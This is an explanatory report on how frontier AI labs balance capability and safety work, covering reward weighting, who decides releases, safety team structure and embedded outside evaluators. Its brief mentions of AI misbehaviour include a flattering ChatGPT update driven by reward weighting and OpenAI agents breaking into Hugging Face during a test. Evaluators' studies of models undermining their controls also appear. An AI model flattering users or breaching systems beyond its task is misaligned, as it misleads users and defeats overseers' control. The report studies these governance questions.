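# How AI labs weigh capability work against safety work on a shared product roadmap

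## What competes for the roadmap, and who takes part

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each keeps a roadmap, an ordered plan of what it will build and release, with dates, staff and computing power assigned. The roadmap includes both capability work and safety work. Capability work aims to make a model or product more capable, faster, cheaper or more attractive to users. Safety work aims to reduce harm from people misusing the model, from the model's own behaviour, or from its makers losing control over it. Both kinds of work use the same computing power and often the same engineers, and both face the same release dates, so doing more of one often means doing less of the other or doing it later.

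### How a model becomes a product

Development starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of data. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training shapes that behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update, describes the process in unusual detail.

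Engineers first fine-tune the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. Engineers choose how much weight to give each signal.

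Staff then run the candidate model on fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. In-house experts talk to it at length, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations come next. For the most capable models, these include tests of whether the model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. If the results look good, a small number of users receive the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. Staff then roll the model out generally and continue to monitor it.

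OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model. A capability improvement and a safety improvement can therefore each look good alone but interfere with each other when combined.

### The four contested resources

The most obvious thing that teams compete for is compute, meaning time on AI chips. Training runs, safety research and customers' requests all need it. OpenAI wants one technical program manager in its Safety Systems team to "create and execute a compute roadmap", so a safety team there has to plan its chip use much as a product team does. Customers also compete with one another. Cat Wu, head of product for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, told the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky that demand for Claude, Anthropic's model, had grown so much that the company stopped supporting the use of ordinary subscriptions with outside tools, and kept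 the capacity for its own products and its paid developer interface (machine transcript in StationLM's *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else*, 2026).

Skilled staff are scarce as well. Anthropic's Safeguards team builds protections for both new model features and new products, so every launch that another team plans adds to its queue. Anthropic's job advertisement *Product Manager, Safeguards* calls for "ruthless prioritization" and for requirements that separate a minimum version of a safeguard from the ideal one. Pay is only weak evidence of which side the labs value more, because the differences may reflect seniority. OpenAI offered $347,000 to $490,000 for a product manager on its core models and $293,000 to $385,000 for one on safety measurement. Anthropic offered more for safeguards ($305,000 to $385,000) than for Claude Code ($285,000 to $305,000).

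Then there is calendar time before release. Wu told Rachitsky that many of her product's features once took six months, and now take a month, a week or even a day. A safety review of five working days hardly shows in a six-month schedule, but it fills a one-week schedule completely. (She was speaking of product features. New models take much longer.)

The last contested resource is the model's behaviour itself, and it is the hardest to see on a plan. In the simplest arrangement the total reward for an answer is a weighted sum:

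R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is its weight. Take made-up numbers. One signal scores accuracy and candour, another scores user approval. A frank answer earns 0.8 and 0.4, a flattering one 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. Nobody has removed the candour signal or made it worse; it simply counts for less. OpenAI believes that something like this happened in its April 2025 update, when a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped to weaken the main signal that had been holding flattery in check.

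### Five kinds of safety work

"Safety" on a roadmap can mean several different kinds of work, and a manager who budgets for them as a single item will misjudge the resources each needs.

Pre-release tests mostly take up time. Many need a nearly finished model, so they fall in the last stretch before launch, when everyone else is waiting. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *Anthropic’s first technical PM on token maxing, the jagged edge* (2026), Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product for research and labs, argued for having tests ready early. She said that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, and that a developer without a test already in place may not notice.

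Safeguards continue to require computing power and work after launch. OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, AI Safety & Safeguards* lists classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests or answers), abuse detection, monitoring, enforcement, human review and changes made in post-training. A classifier uses computing power on each request it checks and will sometimes block a harmless one (a false refusal). Safeguards also create product work. Penn said that before its Fable models, Anthropic had weaker systems for handling requests when a safeguard intervenes. It built new ones so that the user still gets an immediate answer, from an Opus model instead.

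Behaviour training may not need to be scheduled separately, because engineers do it in the same post-training run that makes the model better at coding or conversation. Within that run, its reward signals compete with the others for weight.

Security work protects models, code and internal systems from theft, leaks and tampering. It competes with product work by adding steps to other people's jobs. When Claude Code's source code leaked in 2026, Wu attributed it to human error in a change to the team's release process. The error had passed two layers of human review, and Anthropic responded by adding more protections to the process. Yet in the same interview, Wu described wanting to "remove every single barrier to shipping things". Both aims are reasonable, but extra protections can slow releases.

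Long-term alignment research studies how to make future, more capable systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. It uses chips and researchers that could have gone to the next model, but launches usually don't depend on its results, so it is easy to postpone. Occasionally, safety research leads to a release. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers, engineers and designers turned a finding about Claude's internal workings into a public demonstration within 24 hours. The demonstration was a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, and Penn guessed that it reached about 2,000 people.

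### Work that serves both ends

Some roadmap items count as both capability and safety work. In the Claude 2 period, users told Penn that the model was bad at following instructions. She asked for the exact prompts and responses, and found that roughly 80% of the complaints were about Claude failing to write correct JSON, a strict data format that other software can read. She collected 30 to 40 failures into an evaluation, a set of prompts with known good answers, which gave researchers something they could measure and fix. Later models score close to 100% on it.

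Penn presented this as a matter of usefulness, since a model that cannot keep to a format cannot operate other software. One can reasonably infer a safety benefit too, because a developer's restrictions on a model are also instructions, and a monitoring program needs output that it can read. But better instruction-following also makes the model more useful to someone with bad intentions, so it does not replace a safeguard.

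She made the bolder claim that alignment research makes Claude more useful, because a good thinking partner pushes back on weak ideas. That is plausible, but she has a product to sell and supported the claim with her own experience rather than measurements.

Some work serves both capability and safety, which makes it hard to tell from a company's accounts how much effort goes to each. OpenAI lists factuality and instruction-following among the responsibilities of a post-training team "where new model capabilities get made". In its post-mortem, the company discussed tests for hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, under safety evaluations. Either label is defensible, so a company could count such work as safety to report a large safety effort, or as product work to look commercially focused.

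### Who does what

Product managers connect users to the people who build models. On Penn's team, much of this work is turning vague complaints into specific problems that researchers can work on. When a user complains that "Claude hallucinated", the manager reads the transcript to see whether, for example, Claude failed to search, or found the right document but took the wrong fact from it. Her team also writes a requirements document for every new model, mainly so that product engineers, legal staff and safety staff can see what the company is aiming for. On Claude Code, the tech lead, Boris Cherny, sets out what the product should be in three to six months. Wu plans how to get there and gets marketing, sales, finance and the people who manage computing capacity to agree.

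Research leads direct the training. Penn said Anthropic's heads of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning read evaluation results and the underlying data themselves. Researchers also set long-range aims. Penn recalled that they were discussing how to get a model to operate a computer when the company was founded.

Safety teams write and run tests, build safeguards and investigate misuse. They also have their own product managers. OpenAI's *Product Manager, Multimodal Safety*, for example, describes a product manager who draws up a safety roadmap for audio, image and video models. Program managers keep the process moving. The one described in OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* tracks each launch's risks, planned protections, monitoring and decision points, from early scoping to a review after release. Policy staff judge what a new feature might allow people to do. At Anthropic, a product policy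 manager assesses launches for safety risks and presses for protections with product, legal and engineering colleagues. Executives hear the trade-offs that these groups cannot resolve, and they or people near their level usually give formal approval for major launches.

Product managers decide much of the roadmap within their own product area. The first duty in Anthropic's *Product Manager, Claude Code* is to define the roadmap for part of the product, and none of the three listed duties mentions safety. The Safeguards manager at the same company "owns" the design and deployment of protections. OpenAI's *Product Manager, Core Models* addresses the trade-off more directly, since that manager defines what success means while "balancing model quality, usefulness, latency, safety, reliability, and cost". Whoever defines success has a lot of influence over what gets built, even without a vote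 on the launch. One OpenAI product manager also owns the roadmap for "readiness criteria" in sensitive deployments, which comes close to setting the conditions for release.

The record mostly shows people in these roles advising on launches and company-wide priorities. OpenAI's *Product Manager, Safety Measurement* describes a manager who decides with colleagues how to measure harm, represents the company's main safety metric, and feeds the findings into "critical leadership decisions". The manager influences the evidence, but someone else makes the decision. When asked about restrictions on who may use the strongest models, Penn left policy and export controls to other colleagues and discussed only the product question. None of the duties described here gives anyone the power to stop a model launch.

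Wu said that when priorities compete at Anthropic, teams ask which option matters more to the company's mission of safe AI, and then everyone supports the choice, even when it sets back their own goals. But when Rachitsky asked whether the restriction on outside tools followed from the mission, she answered that reaching more users was among the most important things for Anthropic. Teams could therefore use the mission to justify growth as easily as caution. Her use of "we" also leaves it unclear who made the decision.

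### What the public record can show

Job advertisements show which duties a company wants to fill and whom the new employee will work with, but not whether that person will prevail in disagreements. Titles help even less at Anthropic, where everyone is a "Member of Technical Staff" by design, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's interview with Cherny. Wu said engineers on her team can turn a user's complaint into a finished feature within a week, with almost no involvement from a product manager.

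Interviews come closer to daily practice, but the speakers represent their employers and the setting is friendly. *Anthropic’s first technical PM on token maxing, the jagged edge*, the official Lenny's Newsletter page for Penn's episode, includes a notice that the host "may be an investor in the companies discussed". What speakers remember and choose to emphasize also shapes their accounts. When Wu listed Anthropic's product management teams, about 30 to 40 people in total, she left out safeguards, although the company had advertised for a safeguards product manager.

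A post-mortem can reveal steps that advertising would leave out, such as which tests could block a launch, but the company still chooses which failures to explain and how. Safety frameworks, the published rules on dangerous capabilities and the protections they require, show what a developer has promised but are poor evidence of what it does under deadline. Press reports and former employees can provide some of that missing evidence. Former employees saw the disputes firsthand, but usually from one side, and people who left unhappy may be more likely to talk than people who stayed.

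Outside estimates are useful because the labs do not write them. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to rely mainly on a figure that OpenAI, a direct rival, had given its own investors, so it widened its margin of error. Epoch AI separates computing used for research and development from computing used to serve customers. Safety and capability research both count as research and development, so even a precise total would not show how a lab divides its chips between them.

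## Who holds the decision

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the final decision to release a powerful model has rested with the chief executive, either alone or with one colleague. Safety staff and committees advise, and boards can intervene. The rules are in each company's safety framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and eleven others have since done so.

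### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

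The advisory group depends heavily on the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members and chair, and decides after each one-year term whether members stay. Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". That clause is sensible because otherwise a committee could block a launch by never finishing its review, but it also lets the chief executive proceed without hearing the group's advice.

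The group does make the final decision on whether a doubtful case falls under the framework. A model that falls outside the framework skips the rest of the process.

Accounts of the board committee's powers differ. In September 2024, Jay Peters reported in The Verge that the committee would have authority to delay launches over safety concerns. The framework published seven months later gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to review decisions and demand reports, but it gives the board the power to reverse them. It doesn't require either body to approve a launch in advance.

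OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, adds the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as an overseer of these risks for EU purposes. It refers readers to the older framework for details of who decides.

In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a new version of that older framework was on the way. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team the same month and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). But OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds when it rated its new model Astra on 1 September.

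OpenAI is also moving some decisions earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safety reviews before a model moves to each new stage, from research to internal use to outside release. It says these decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which suggests the group doesn't see all of them.

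### Anthropic

The 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy. Under the policy, the chief executive and this officer jointly decided whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold and whether to deploy it. They had to send their decision and the evidence behind it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

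Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its public summary of the changes (Anthropic, 2026) describes new safety roadmaps and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models, but mentions no change in who makes the final decision.

Anthropic set up the Trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company, and planned for them to choose a majority of the board within four years. Under version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, has approval over the reviewers and is entitled to regular briefings. None of these powers lets it stop a launch. Its strongest influence is slow and indirect, through its choice of directors, who can replace a chief executive.

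Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Under version 3.1, the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. Where a pause is optional, safety staff have to persuade the chief executive because they can't point to a rule that requires it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

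The other four companies' 2025 frameworks give less detail about individual decision-makers. Google DeepMind's framework assigned internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve the response when a model reached a warning level. Microsoft's gave the final decision to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, who acted on a written recommendation. Meta's barred the release of a model at "high" risk and required a halt to development at "critical". xAI's planned to give each main danger a "risk owner" responsible for reducing it, but that role doesn't settle who approves the release. Companies revise these documents often, so details may have changed.

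OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but Microsoft did not. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each signatory promised to set up an independent board committee to receive safety reports.

| Company and text | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who must be told |
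|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board | Board safety committee; the public, for major launches |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (decision as in the 2025 text) | Internal teams, sometimes outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Board and Trust, before deployment |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Staff who test the model and draft a response | Internal safety and compliance councils | Google's senior management and its parent's board | Board committee, under the accord |
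| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Internal and outside experts | Senior company leaders | Board | Board committee, under the accord |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | Risk owners | Company management | Board | Board committee, under the accord |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | Staff who assess capabilities and protections | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Chief executive and board | The deciding officers receive the assessment |

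For the last four companies, the "overrule" column reflects a board's ordinary authority over management. That authority can be weak in practice. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its board would struggle to overrule him for long.

### A hypothetical release at OpenAI

Imagine a model that is much better than its predecessor at finding security flaws in software. A product manager wants it in the company's coding product in six weeks.

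1. **Scope.** The product manager proposes who will get the model, with which features and when. These choices can trigger a review by themselves. Letting customers fine-tune an existing model, for example, may make its earlier safety reports out of date.
2. **Capability tests.** Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached a dangerous threshold, or it can ask for a deeper study by experts. That study could take up much of the six weeks, and the framework gives the product manager no vote on it.
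3. **Safeguards.** Suppose the model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity because it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Staff must now write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each and the evidence that it works. The product manager has the most influence here, because many protections are also product decisions, such as identity checks, usage limits or a smaller group of first customers.
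4. **Recommendation.** The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections insufficient and propose others. The framework asks it to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.
5. **Decision.** The chief executive or his designee decides, and may accept whatever risk remains. This is the point at which he can proceed against the group's advice.
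6. **Oversight.** The board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. If neither does anything, the release goes ahead.

The framework also states that OpenAI does not deploy a High-level model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The chief executive makes the final judgement on whether they do. If he disagreed with the advisory group, he could judge the safeguards sufficient without claiming a right to break the rule.

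Outsiders might never learn of the disagreement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the framework doesn't list the group's recommendation among the required disclosures. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

### The same release at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the product manager for the coding tool would propose the features and the date, and a product manager on the Safeguards team would be responsible for the protections. Researchers would test the model against the policy's thresholds and write up the results.

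Under the 2025 procedure, that report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The chief executive could overrule a product manager, a safety researcher or an outside expert, but the text named the officer as a fellow decision-maker, not an adviser. On paper, then, he needed the officer's agreement, unlike the chief executive of OpenAI. How much protection this gives depends on how willing the officer is to refuse. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, who has the standing to disagree with the chief executive but also a large stake in the company's success.

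The board and the Trust would then learn of the decision before the launch, so they could object, but the policy didn't require their consent. Under the 2026 changes, the Trust could also ask outside reviewers to examine the Risk Report. An employee who thought the company had broken its policy could report it, or make an informal inquiry first, through channels that Anthropic expanded in early 2026.

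The first judgement is whether the model has reached a threshold at all. The more subjective that judgement is, the more power it gives whoever makes it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

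### Flattery, dependence and other everyday behaviour

A model that flatters its users, or encourages lonely people to depend on it, would probably not go through any of these steps. OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To get its own tracked category, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Emotional dependence would probably not meet the last condition, because it usually builds up gradually and a developer can retrain the model.

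OpenAI applied this reasoning to persuasion in April 2025, when it removed the category from the framework for not meeting the criteria. It now handles persuasion through the Model Spec, rules on political use, and investigations of misuse. The newer governance framework includes "harmful manipulation", but only in the sense of organized efforts such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory and says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

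The main standard for everyday behaviour is the Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganized it in October 2026 around five values, including honesty, human agency and care. The company added that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. If every model falls somewhat short, someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable for launch, and the Preparedness Framework does not assign that decision to anyone. Much of that discretion has belonged to the product and post-training leaders who define what a successful model is.

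Letting product leaders decide on changes to a chatbot's tone has some advantages. Product managers read more user conversations than board members do, and a chief executive cannot personally approve every change. A company can also withdraw a flattering update within days, which it cannot do with a biological weapon. But withdrawing an update does not undo the harm to someone who made a bad decision because of it. Product leaders may also be accountable for how much people use the product, and users often like flattery. After its faulty update of April 2025, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as possible reasons to block a launch. This policy gives product leaders less discretion, but it does not create an independent group to check how they use it.

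### The Bing test in India

The best-known case of a company bypassing a safety board involved OpenAI and Microsoft, which had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review releases of OpenAI's most powerful models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which neither company had yet released.

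Microsoft's spokesman first denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he corrected himself and said that Bing had run small tests that included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. The correction makes the central claim fairly secure, because it came from the company with the most reason to deny it.

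The case also shows that a board can reverse only the decisions it knows about. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey writes that a member of OpenAI's board learned of the Indian test from an employee, after a long meeting in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it.

This case is limited evidence, however, because the test was small, it took place before either company had published a safety framework, and the company that skipped the review was OpenAI's partner, not OpenAI. It supports only the narrower point that a joint approval rule may fail if one partner can launch on its own systems without technical clearance from the other.

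### Other tests of the written rules

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The longer interval may well have led to better tests, but Anthropic was judging its own missed deadline and setting its own new one. Few outsiders would have known of these lapses if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

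For cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called "Critical", for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra had become its first Critical model. Two weeks earlier, the promised update was still in preparation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), although OpenAI had already paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI released another Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6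 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

OpenAI paused some work and limited access to GPT-6 Cyber. It has also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, so the chief executive can use their authority to stop a release as well as to approve one. But the key condition of OpenAI's rule was that it specify adequate safeguards before continuing, and OpenAI itself decides when it has met that condition.

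### Product managers and unclear responsibility

*Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers*, a 2025 study by Genevieve Smith, Natalia Luka and colleagues, provides some evidence about what happens lower in an organization. The researchers interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 300 people in product management and related roles around the world to learn how they put their employers' promises of responsible AI into practice.

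Most respondents were unsure what "responsibility" meant in their work. Many assumed another team was handling the ethical questions, and many lacked clear incentives or guidance. Support from senior leaders mattered when commercial and ethical aims conflicted. Without it, some managers still took small steps that didn't require permission, such as adding checks within their own team or handling data more strictly.

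The study is limited evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic because it relied on self-reports, mainly from people who used generative AI in other companies' products rather than people who built frontier models. Frontier labs also employ safety specialists whom product managers can ask. But this could worsen one of the problems the study found, because a product manager who knows there is a safety team may find it even easier to assume that the team has dealt with a problem. The frameworks do little to prevent this for everyday behaviour, because they name no one as responsible for it.

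### Evaluators inside the company

Pressure for outside scrutiny grew after July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

Outside testers had usually seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the developer is using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot judge by testing the model. Apollo says the Hugging Face incident arose much too early in development for pre-release tests to catch.

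In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations:

- Apollo would place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
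- Transluce, a research lab, would spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so it looks more like a contractor than an auditor.

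Critics said that this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' announcements support much of the article's description of the limits.

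The rules on publication are more generous than those on access. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

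As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A second Transluce project, planned for early 2027, would come closest by including information on how test results affect release decisions.

The assessors' published terms cover access and reporting, with no mention of a power to hold back a model. The assessors would instead influence decisions by giving the chief executive, the board and the public evidence that OpenAI did not produce itself. That evidence could matter a great deal if it arrives before a decision, but a report published months after a launch could only affect the next one.

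### What the accord adds

The White House accord goes further into company structure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies must monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. OpenAI has said that its embedded assessments help meet the commitment to outside evaluation.

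The accord doesn't create a government auditor or require a common testing method, so each company can choose its own evaluator and negotiate the terms. It is also voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that President Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

The accord's four commitments don't give the auditor power to stop a release. The board committee has a somewhat stronger role, since it must "ensure any issues identified are remediated". A committee could read that as authority to delay a launch until the company fixes a problem, or it could accept a promise to fix the problem later. The accord formally changes little at OpenAI, which already had such a committee. It could change more at companies whose frameworks give the board no specific role, if the new committees learn of problems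 in time to act on them.

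## Where safety staff sit and how they work with product teams

A chief executive or a board can act only on problems that someone has found and reported, and at an AI lab safety staff usually do this. What they find depends on whether they work beside the people building a model or check the result afterwards. It also matters who manages them, which a lab can decide separately from where they work. For example, a safety engineer can work with a product team every day while a head of safety, who has no product to ship, decides her pay and promotion.

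### Three arrangements

Take an invented feature that lets a chatbot remember a user's past conversations. The product team wants to release it in eight weeks.

With a separate safety team, the builders finish the feature and then hand it over for review, perhaps in week seven. The reviewers get the design, the test results and anything else the builders wrote down, but they probably won't hear that an engineer felt uneasy in week two. The head of safety sets the reviewers' priorities, so a product lead has little power to punish them for finding a problem, but they find it late. If memory makes the chatbot more likely to play along with a user's delusions, the fix may require a change to training, and in week seven the reviewers can do little except ask for a delay or accept a patch.

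A safety specialist placed inside the product team hears about a new feature in week one, when changing it might take an afternoon. She reads the team's messages and sees early versions fail. But the product lead has a large say in what she works on, and any delay she causes affects the colleagues she sits with. After a year, she may judge risks much as they do. She also sees only one product, so if she finds a fault in it, she may not notice that the voice team's product has the same one.

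In a mixed arrangement, some safety staff work inside the product teams, while a central group sets common tests and reviews the results. The central group hears early warnings informally and gets written evidence later. It and the product lead both direct the embedded staff's time, so they may argue about whose task comes first. The central group's independence depends on whether it has enough people to rerun tests or only time to read the embedded staff's reports. Each group may also assume that the other has checked something, a habit that Smith, Luka and colleagues found among product managers.

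On paper, OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have some safety staff who work on a launch as it takes shape and others who judge the test results later.

The rules for OpenAI's new outside assessors suggest that much useful information never reaches a formal report. According to ITPro, the assessors can receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. But if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. Sydney Von Arx, who objected to the assessors' lack of Slack access, said that employees "tell you what you're missing", and safety staff embedded in a product team hear such remarks in everyday conversation.

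### OpenAI in the summer of 2026

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff twice in the summer of 2026, or perhaps only once, depending on whose account is right.

On 10 July Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving and that the company was putting its safety and research teams under one leader. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Heidecke's work had covered alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities, so his department both shaped models and checked them. Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety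 organisation under a research lead.

Chen explained the merger by saying that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The merger wasn't a response to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's technical report dates to 11–13 July.

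In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in other teams reportedly took over its subjects, including biological risk and cybersecurity. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* described the change as "staff cuts", but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since arriving from Anthropic in February, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

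OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement, so it doesn't count as a separate denial. Constantin's article now opens with the denial and an admission that her outlet should have asked for comment first. It also notes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The OECD's entry on the case reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in August, so it should also count as disputed.

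Both sides accept that separate senior leads are responsible for different dangers, such as cybersecurity and biological risk. OpenAI adds that these leads share a boss. The two sides still disagree about whether the leads form a team. OpenAI's statement would be true if the three leads who report to Jain had a common plan, a common budget and staff who move between subjects, but also if they were specialists in three research groups who each met her once a week.

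The difference matters because dangers overlap. A model that can break into computers and also speed up AI research may be more dangerous than either specialist's results suggest. Constantin's main criticism was that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI could reasonably answer that Jain has one, or that the Safety Advisory Group does, since it reviews results from every category. But the group is a committee of busy leaders who read reports and don't run the tests themselves. It may also have lost experience when Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired it in 2025, left OpenAI that July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios also relayed a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's strongest models were undergoing a "messy reorganization", so an organisation chart from August may soon have been out of date.

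### OpenAI's work with clinicians

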